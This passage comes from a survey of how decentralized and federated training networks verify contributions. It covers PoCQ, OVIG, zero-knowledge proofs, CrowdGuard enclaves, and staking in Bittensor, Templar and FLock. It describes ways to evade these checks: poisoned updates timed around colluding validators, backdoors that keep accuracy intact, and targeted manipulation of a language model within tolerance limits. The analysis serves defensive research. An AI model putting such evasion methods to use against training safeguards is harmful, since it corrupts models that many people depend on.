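| 9 bad-mouthing validators | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |
| 6 bad-mouthing validators and 4 Fang poisoners | the 6 validators | 4 suspended | 67.72% |
| 4 trainers who resend their own old updates | 4 | 0 | 77.15% |
| 4 trainers who copy another's update | 4 | 0 | 77.65% |
| 4 trainers who resend old updates with small changes | 2 | 0 | 74.93% |
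| 4 trainers who copy another's update with small changes | 0 | 0 | 77.20% |

PoCQ removed all the bad-mouthing validators, even when they made up 45% of the network, without removing any honest participants. They were easy to catch because a vote to reject a normal update contradicts the true numbers. Abed and colleagues report no run in which validators falsified the cosine to match their vote or a trainer used the challenge, so the runs support the public checks but do not test the challenge.

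In the run with Fang poisoners, removing dishonest validators increased the poisoners' share of the network. The four poisoners started as 20% of the network. Their share rose to 29% after PoCQ removed the six bad-mouthing validators, and to 40% after it also suspended four honest participants.

Accuracy stayed at 77.6% in an earlier test where sign-flipping attackers also made up 40% of the network. The results probably differ because PoCQ excludes most flipped updates but accepts most Fang updates, so the Fang poisoners had the same share of the average as of the network.

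PoCQ catches exact copies because identical updates have identical hashes. Changing one parameter slightly gives a copy a new hash but leaves the update's length and direction almost the same. PoCQ removed none of the four participants who submitted slightly changed copies of another trainer's update. It suspended two of the four who made small changes to their own old updates, because their reputation had fallen too low.

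Because trainers commit first, a copier can get a current update only if its author shares it privately. One person with two identities could do this easily, training once and gaining reputation and voting power for both. Abed and colleagues point out that the copies did not measurably reduce accuracy, but extra voting power can do harm later.

The rule against copying may also exclude honest trainers. The published hash covers the update but not the trainer's identity. An attacker that sees an honest trainer's hash before it reaches the ledger could sign and publish the same hash first, making the honest trainer look like the copier. The attacker could not produce a matching update and would lose its own place, but the honest trainer would already be excluded. Including the participant's blockchain address in the hash, as DICE does, would prevent this.

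### Trainers with accomplices on the committee

In PoCQ, only a trainer whose update was rejected may challenge a vote, and only a vote on that update. Abed and colleagues chose this rule so that challenges can never outnumber rejections. The rule protects honest trainers from bad-mouthing but does nothing about validators who help a poisoner.

Suppose a trainer flips the signs of its update. The layer lengths stay normal, so the public length check doesn't detect the change. An accomplice on the committee publishes a cosine of +0.3 instead of the true −0.3 and votes to accept. The vote agrees with the published numbers, and the trainer has no reason to complain. An honest validator on the same committee may have published −0.4, but it used different references, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the accomplice lied. The honest validator also has no right to demand the accomplice's references.

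The accomplices need more than half of the committee's voting weight. With 20 participants, eight of them dishonest, equal reputations and randomly chosen committees of five, a dishonest trainer has at least three accomplices among its judges 24% of the time. With four dishonest participants, the figure is 1%.

PoCQ's timetable makes the problem worse. The previous block determines the assignments, so a trainer knows its validators before it commits to an update. It can send a poisoned update when it has enough accomplices on the committee and an honest one otherwise, so it avoids rejection and keeps its reputation. With eight dishonest participants, about two poisoned updates would enter the average in every round.

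The network could draw validators after the trainers have committed, so that nobody can choose when to cheat. It could also let any participant challenge an accepted update, or pick some votes at random and demand the inputs behind them. Both checks would expose more updates, so a hospital network would have to weigh them against privacy.

### Repeating a random sample of the work

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relies on random checks to verify outsourced training. A model owner pays an outside company to adapt a model and wants to know whether the company followed instructions. The owner publishes the starting model, the training data, the order in which to use the data and every other setting. The company trains the model, saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes a hash that commits it to all the checkpoints. After the hash is published, a public random number determines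 which training intervals a committee will repeat.

An honest repeat does not give exactly the same numbers. Processors round after each addition and add numbers in different orders, so small differences build up. Su and colleagues measured these differences on ten types of graphics processor by comparing gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change next. They recorded the size of the differences at the median, the 90th percentile and other points of the distribution. In the attack tests, the committee rejected an interval if its differences exceeded three times the recorded limit at any of these points.

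The researchers tested four shortcuts on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The company skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision or altered the input data. In each test, 200 of 1,000 intervals contained the shortcut, and the check flagged all 200 and none of the honest ones.

Another test used an attacker that knew the limits and, while staying within them, pushed the model as hard as it could towards chosen wrong answers. It targeted the 100 examples on which each model was least sure of its correct answer. Without any check, the attack succeeded on 86% of targets for the language model Qwen3-4B and on all targets for the other two models tested. With the check, it never succeeded. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed such an attack. In a related run, all ten targeted manipulations worked, but the image classifier's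 accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

A committee of five that repeats 5% of a million training steps adds 14.3% to the computation. One checkpoint every 2,000 steps gives 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. A company that cheats in 50 intervals is caught about 93% of the time, but one that cheats in a single interval is caught 5% of the time.

Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for this setting, which seems to cover little more than the computing cost a cheat would save. If the company gained $1,000 from outside by corrupting one interval, their formula would require a deposit roughly $21,000 larger.

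Two assumptions limit the method's use in federated learning. The committee needs the training data to repeat the work, and Su and colleagues state that their design offers no data privacy during audits. The committee also decides by majority vote, and the design assumes that most members are honest. Repeating the work makes honest members agree, but it does not expose a dishonest majority.

### Proving a score without showing the images

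Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need to share data. In ZK-HybridFL, by Taherpour and Wang, each trainer proves how well its model performs on its own hidden test images. The trainer publishes the model $W$, a commitment $C$ to the test images and a claimed loss $\ell$. It then publishes a proof of this statement:

$$\text{there is a batch } D \text{ with } \mathrm{Commit}(D)=C \text{ and } \mathrm{loss}(W,D)=\ell$$

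If the trainer tests a different model, swaps the images or misreports the loss, the proof fails. Anyone can check a proof in about a tenth of a second without seeing the images. A one-time setup produces the keys for making and checking proofs, and anyone who kept its secret numbers could forge proofs. Taherpour and Wang assign the setup to the oracle committee, which also settles disputes.

Producing a proof takes much longer than checking one. For an image classifier with 1.3 million parameters, a proof over ten images took 665 seconds on a 16-core processor and 76 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, with a 31-gigabyte key. A training round with this model takes 24 to 30 seconds. Taherpour and Wang let participants keep training while the proof runs in the background, but a participant that had to prove every round would fall further and further behind unless it had about three of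 these graphics processors.

In simulations with 15 participants on MNIST, 15% of them resubmitted old models. When another 5% added noise to their updates and built on one another's blocks, ZK-HybridFL's accuracy was about 99%, and when 30% did, it was 88%. The accuracy of ChainFL, an earlier design that tests models on a public dataset, fell from 70% to 50%. Noise raises a model's loss, so an honest proof reveals the damage. But a backdoored model that classifies ordinary images correctly has a low loss, which its trainer can prove truthfully. The proof covers only the model's score, not how the trainer produced the model.

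Taherpour and Wang acknowledge that a dishonest trainer could also pick images on which its model does well, or invent easy ones, and then "prove the accuracy honestly". Their remedy is a public set of 400 test examples. Any participant may test the model on these and file a challenge if its loss differs from the claimed loss by more than 0.01. The oracle committee then votes on the challenge.

This remedy again requires a public dataset and a trusted majority, which proofs were meant to replace. It also puts honest trainers with unusual data at risk, since a hospital's private images will often give a loss that differs from the public one by more than 0.01. The penalties are also inconsistent, because the security argument in the supplement relies on a dishonest trainer losing stake every time it is caught, but the main text exempts trainers who submit invalid blocks, to avoid punishing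 honest mistakes.

Two further proofs check that an update is neither too large nor too small and that it changes how the model responds to the public examples. In a test with five dishonest participants, these checks rejected 481 of 500 updates that contributed almost nothing. They help against free-riders, but a poisoned update of normal size that changes the model's behaviour would pass both.

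### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents the rest of the computer cannot read. The processor can also prove to a remote computer which program is running in the enclave. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) uses enclaves so that validators can test one another's models on private data without seeing the models.

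The server and every client run enclaves, and each side checks the other's program before sending anything. The server's enclave forwards the trained models to the clients' enclaves. Each client's enclave runs its owner's images through the models and compares every layer's output with that of the same layer in the current shared model. A backdoor may leave the final label of an ordinary image unchanged, but it usually changes how some of the inner layers respond. The program uses statistical tests to look for models that respond differently, removes the smaller group and repeats until the remaining models look alike.

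The enclave guarantees that the approved program ran but has no control over the data that its owner supplies. Rieger and colleagues write that enclaves protect the models' confidentiality, "but not the votes' integrity". A client can feed in images chosen to make a poisoned model look normal or a clean one look suspicious, and the program will process them correctly and sign the result.

CrowdGuard therefore still needs an honest majority. Each client submits a ballot with its verdict on every model. The server's enclave sorts the ballots into two groups, discards the smaller one and adopts the most common ballot in the larger, so the defence fails if the liars form the larger group. Grouping ballots is still safer than counting votes for each model separately, where 49 liars among 100 clients would need only one mistaken honest vote to reach a tie.

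In most experiments, nine of 20 clients sent backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and one run had 49 attackers among 100 clients. Except in the first round of training from random parameters, CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and accepted every honest one across many mixes of data and types of attack. In that first round it accepted every model, but the backdoor did not take hold, and CrowdGuard caught the attackers in the next round. Rieger and colleagues also tested BaFFLe, whose validators look only at the final labels, against an attack designed to be inconspicuous. The backdoor worked on 80% of the attacker's inputs under BaFFLe and on none under CrowdGuard.

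A client took 29.5 seconds to check 20 models in an enclave, compared with 12.8 seconds on a graphics processor without one. Clients must also trust the hardware. Researchers have extracted data from enclaves by measuring side effects of their calculations, and Rieger and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis.

### Correct calculations on false data

These methods verify calculations, and a calculation can be correct even if the data are false. Suppose a hospital relabels its images of tumours as healthy tissue before training begins, then follows every rule. Its update would match its hash in PoCQ. If the hospital declared the relabelled images as its training data, an OVIG committee that repeated the training would get the same result. If its test images had the same false labels, a ZK-HybridFL proof would correctly show a low loss. An enclave would confirm that the approved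 program processed the images.

OVIG avoids this problem in its own setting because the customer chooses the data. The altered inputs it caught differed from a dataset the owner had already published. In federated learning, each trainer supplies its own data, and nobody else holds a correct version to compare it with.

| Method | What others can verify | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
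| PoCQ | That a vote follows from the published lengths and, after a challenge, from the updates' directions | That most of the reference updates are honest |
| OVIG | That sampled parts of the training followed the declared settings and data | The declared data and most of the committee |
| ZK-HybridFL | That a model has the stated loss on a hidden set of images | The choice of images, the setup and most of the oracle committee |
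| CrowdGuard | That the approved program ran | The images each client supplied, the hardware and most of the clients |

If participants committed to a dataset before the first round, they could no longer pick new test images to suit each model, but they could still commit to false labels. A trusted laboratory could sign the labels, but participants would then depend on that laboratory.

PoCQ can prove a vote false because its validators do not choose their evidence. Each validator receives the other trainers' updates by public assignment and contributes only its own update, which it has committed to in advance. Designs that use private images cannot prove a vote false, because a validator that tests accuracy on its own images can produce almost any verdict by choosing the images, and checking the calculation will not reveal this.

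PoCQ gives up information in return, because an update's length and direction do not show how the model classifies a tumour. An honest validator can therefore publish correct numbers, pass every check and still approve a LIE update. The tests most likely to detect a hidden backdoor use private images, and lies about the results of those tests are the hardest to prove.

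## What do running networks with staked validators show?

Some public networks pay strangers to train models and let validators who hold tokens score the results. The largest is Bittensor. Templar is a training project built on it, and FLock.io is the London company that helped fund the deposit scheme by Dong and colleagues. These networks mostly train language models on public text, not classifiers on private images, so they are better evidence of how validators behave when real money is involved than of how well peers detect a poisoned classifier.

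### How Bittensor pays its validators

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one task, such as language modelling or image generation. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Miners do the subnet's work and validators score it. Of each subnet's new tokens, 41% go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Subnet 9, where miners train language models, used to give the whole reward to the best model, until *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) introduced a design in which miners train one model together and validators continually measure each miner's share of the work.

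A validator's scores count in proportion to the stake behind it, which includes tokens that other people have delegated to it. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the formulas. Both authors work for FLock.io, a competitor of Bittensor, and Sun also co-wrote the deposit scheme. For each miner $j$, the network calculates a ceiling:

$$\bar W_j = \max\Big\{\,w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge 0.5\Big\}$$

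$W_{ij}$ is validator $i$'s score for the miner and $S_i$ is the validator's share of the stake. The ceiling is the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake, and the network lowers any higher score to it.

Suppose four validators with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the stake score a miner 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Validators with 60% of the stake gave at least 0.2, so the ceiling is 0.2 and the 0.9 counts as 0.2. A small validator therefore can't do much to inflate an accomplice's pay. The rule offers no similar protection against low scores. If validators with 60% of the stake score an honest miner at 0, the ceiling is 0 and the miner earns nothing, whatever the others score it. Any group with more than half of the stake can therefore deny any miner its pay.

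Validators earn more if they hold more stake and if their scores stay in line with the consensus, but none of the formulas takes tokens out of the stake of a validator that strays. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Bittensor stake as tokens "placed at risk" and mentions penalties for dishonest validators, without specifying any. The penalties described in Bittensor's own guide to copying are lower rewards. In these accounts, stake works mainly as voting power and a claim on income, which is a weaker deterrent than a deposit that the network can slash.

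### Validators who copy

Paying validators to agree gave them a reason to stop testing. Bittensor publishes validators' scores, which it calls weights, so that anyone can check the payments. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to wait for the scores, calculate the stake-weighted median for each miner and submit it as their own score. The median predicts the consensus better than any single validator's honest judgement can, so copiers earned more per token than validators who did the work. An honest validator that was first to notice an unusually good miner earned less, because the ceiling cut off its high score.

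Copying also attracts delegators, who look for high returns. *Weight Copying*, by Taostats, a company that publishes Bittensor data, adds that some miners ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator may therefore need good returns, which copying provides, to attract enough stake to test miners properly.

Bittensor counters copying by hiding the scores for a while, using a form of commit and reveal, so that copiers see only old ones. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper by the organisation Opentensor, tested the idea on real scores from 30 subnets over 13,680 blocks, or about 46 hours. The researchers added a simulated validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus, and compared its return per token with that of the median validator.

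In 20 subnets, hiding the scores for between 1.2 and 22.8 hours pushed the copier's return below the median. In the other ten, none of the delays tried was long enough to do so. Even on five subnets where copying paid poorly, the copier earned about 95% of the median return, and it had no testing costs.

Instead of copying, a validator could stop validating and delegate its tokens to another validator. Validators keep 18% of their delegators' earnings by default, so delegating would pay better only if copying returned less than 82% of the median, which did not happen in any of the 30 subnets. The simulation uses a short, two-day sample and leaves out validators' reactions to the delay, but it suggests that hiding scores reduced the advantage of copying without removing the incentive to copy.

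According to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, a version that encrypts the scores dates from December 2024. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes the staking firm TrustedStake as saying that the difference in yield between copiers and other validators is now negligible. The firm has an interest in this claim, since it attributes the result partly to its own system for spreading customers' tokens among validators. Even with a negligible difference in yield, copying would still be more profitable because copiers avoid the cost of testing.

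Bittensor acknowledges in the guide, last updated in August 2026, that hiding scores works only if miners' performance changes during the delay. If the ranking stays the same, copying old scores works as well as copying new ones, and "nothing can prevent weight copying". Subnet owners can design tasks that require miners to keep improving. This might be difficult for a network that trains one classifier among a fixed group of hospitals, because a hospital that sent good updates last week will probably send good ones this week.

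### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun collected daily records of stake and rewards from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active. They found that both stake and rewards were extremely concentrated.

| Measure within each subnet | Median subnet | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stake held by the top 1% of wallets | 90% | 38% to almost 100% |
| Stake held by the top 1% of validators | 66% | 30% to 98% |
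| Rewards paid to the top 1% of wallets | 24% | 12% to 57% |
| Rewards paid to the top 1% of validators | 69% | 33% to almost 100% |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held 51% of the stake, which would be enough to set the ceiling for every miner.

The figures for all wallets somewhat exaggerate the problem because they include miners, who need little stake to do their job, so the figures for validators alone are a better guide. Lui and Sun calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared stake shares. The median for validators was 0.06, the same as for 17 validators with equal stakes, whereas DICE's security guarantee can require well over a thousand validators. One person may also own several wallets, which would make control even more concentrated than these figures show.

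Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards stake more than quality. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), which is largely what the reward formulas prescribe. Among miners it was 0.50 to 0.80, whereas the correlation between reward and "trust", a score for how well validators rate a miner, was only 0.10 to 0.30. However, miners' rewards may increase their stake rather than the reverse, because miners who earn more have more tokens to stake. Trust is also a poor measure of quality if many validators copy their scores.

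Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile. Applied to the past data, this cap raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Large holders could get around it by splitting their tokens among several wallets, and the past data can't show whether they would.

The study has a clear conflict of interest, but it uses public records that others can check. Its main limitation is that the data end the day before Bittensor introduced dTAO, an upgrade that changed how the network divides new tokens among subnets. Lui and Sun expect the upgrade to affect concentration but left measuring the effect to later work.

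### Templar and the validator with the most stake

Templar is closer to federated learning than most of Bittensor, because its participants, called peers, train one shared model by exchanging updates. Anyone with suitable hardware can join. The project's scoring system, Gauntlet, measures how much a peer's update improves the model:

$$\text{score}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p,\, D)$$

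$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the current parameters, $\Delta_p$ the update that peer $p$ submits, which the formula subtracts, and $D$ a random sample of the training text. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, the score is 0.02. A similar before-and-after test failed in VBFL. Gauntlet's task is easier because all peers train on text from the same public collection and the validator applies only a small fraction $\beta$ of the update. Like SLVR, Gauntlet ranks the peers instead of using a fixed limit.

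Public data also help against trainers who copy others' updates. The validator assigns each trainer its own portion of the text and checks whether the trainer's update improves the model more on that portion than on other text, which a copied update usually won't do. Hospitals could not use this check, because their validators have no access to the trainers' data.

In 2025, Lidin and colleagues reported on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model that Templar's peers had trained over 20,000 rounds. It did about as well as a conventionally trained model, scoring 59.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 58.9%.

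Each round of that run combined the updates of the 15 highest-rated peers, but the validators could test only five peers per round. At least ten updates therefore entered the model without being tested that round, because of their senders' earlier ratings. A dishonest peer could build up a good rating and then send a harmful update. The system gave every update equal weight, which limited the damage any one could do, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that undetected malicious peers remain a risk.

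The second weakness was that the validator with the most stake acted in part as a central server, supplying the list of 15 peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and suggest that later versions could decentralise both. A peer was free to ignore the list, but its model would then have drifted away from the validator's. Once the difference became too large, each check would have cut part of the peer's score by a quarter.

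*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run that trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 different peers took part, each with eight or more high-end graphics processors. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in a round and a validator selected 16.9 of them. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size.

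These results show that open participation can produce a working model at a far larger scale than the simulations. They are weak evidence that nobody poisoned it, because benchmarks of ordinary questions could easily miss a backdoor. The earlier paper reports that equalising the updates greatly reduced the impact of misbehaving peers, but does not give their number or describe what they sent. Its simulations included a peer that fell behind and one that trained on extra data, but no poisoner or lying validator. Attackers may also have had little to gain, since peers earned tokens for useful updates and few people depended on the finished models.

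### Who can change the rules

In April 2026, Templar's developer, Covenant AI, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three-person group that approves network upgrades, cutting off the company's token income, and selling tokens to pressure it. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

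Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend a subnet's income. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says he sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets, worth less than 1% of what he had invested in its teams. Such sales reduce a subnet's income, but he said any token holder could make them. He did not respond to the claim about the upgrade group.

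The dispute did not settle who was right, but it shows a limit of staking. Deposits and rewards bind validators only as long as the rules stay the same, and whoever controls upgrades can change the rules. Every TAO holder also lost money when the price fell, including validators who had been honest.

### FLock.io's two systems

*Introduction to FLock.io*, part of the company's documentation, describes its two training systems. In one of them, AI Arena, participants stake tokens, train models and submit them for scoring. The company's own team creates all the tasks. Validators also stake tokens. According to the *Validator Guide*, they run a script that FLock.io supplies and upload the loss of each language model they test. Honest validators should therefore largely agree, unlike validators who test on private images, but they will all miss any problem that the script fails to detect.

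Validators' pay depends on their stake, the number of models they check and how close their scores are to the consensus, according to the documentation page *Validator*. The network calculates the consensus outside the blockchain, which makes it harder for outsiders to check. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the consensus as a stake-weighted average, which favours large holders even when they are wrong. If a dishonest validator with 8,000 tokens gives a model 0.3 and two honest ones with 2,000 each give it 0.9, the consensus is 0.5. The dishonest score is 0.2 away from the consensus and the honest scores are 0.4 away, so the dishonest validator gets the better accuracy rating. Bittensor's ceiling would also follow the large validator, because it holds two thirds of the stake.

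Cheng and colleagues, some of whom work for FLock.io, also report that their system cut the success rate of attacks on a language model with about 70 billion parameters by more than 68%. They simulated eight government agencies on a single cluster of 64 graphics processors. The result may be evidence about the training method, but not about how strangers with tokens at stake behave.

FL Alliance, the second system, comes closest to the schemes in the research literature. Participants improve a model by federated learning, vote on the result and can lose tokens. The documentation presents majority voting and slashing as the defence against poisoning, but is unclear about whether a dishonest participant loses stake or rewards. According to one passage, participants who act dishonestly "or fail to reach consensus" may lose staked tokens, which would also punish honest dissenters. According to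 the entry on poisoning, slashing reduces the attacker's rewards.

People who delegate tokens to a participant share its risk, and FLock.io disclaims liability for their losses from slashing. A dishonest participant can therefore risk other people's deposits along with its own. The security overview in FLock.io's documentation gives no figures for how often the network has slashed anyone, or how many of those slashed had sent poisoned updates.
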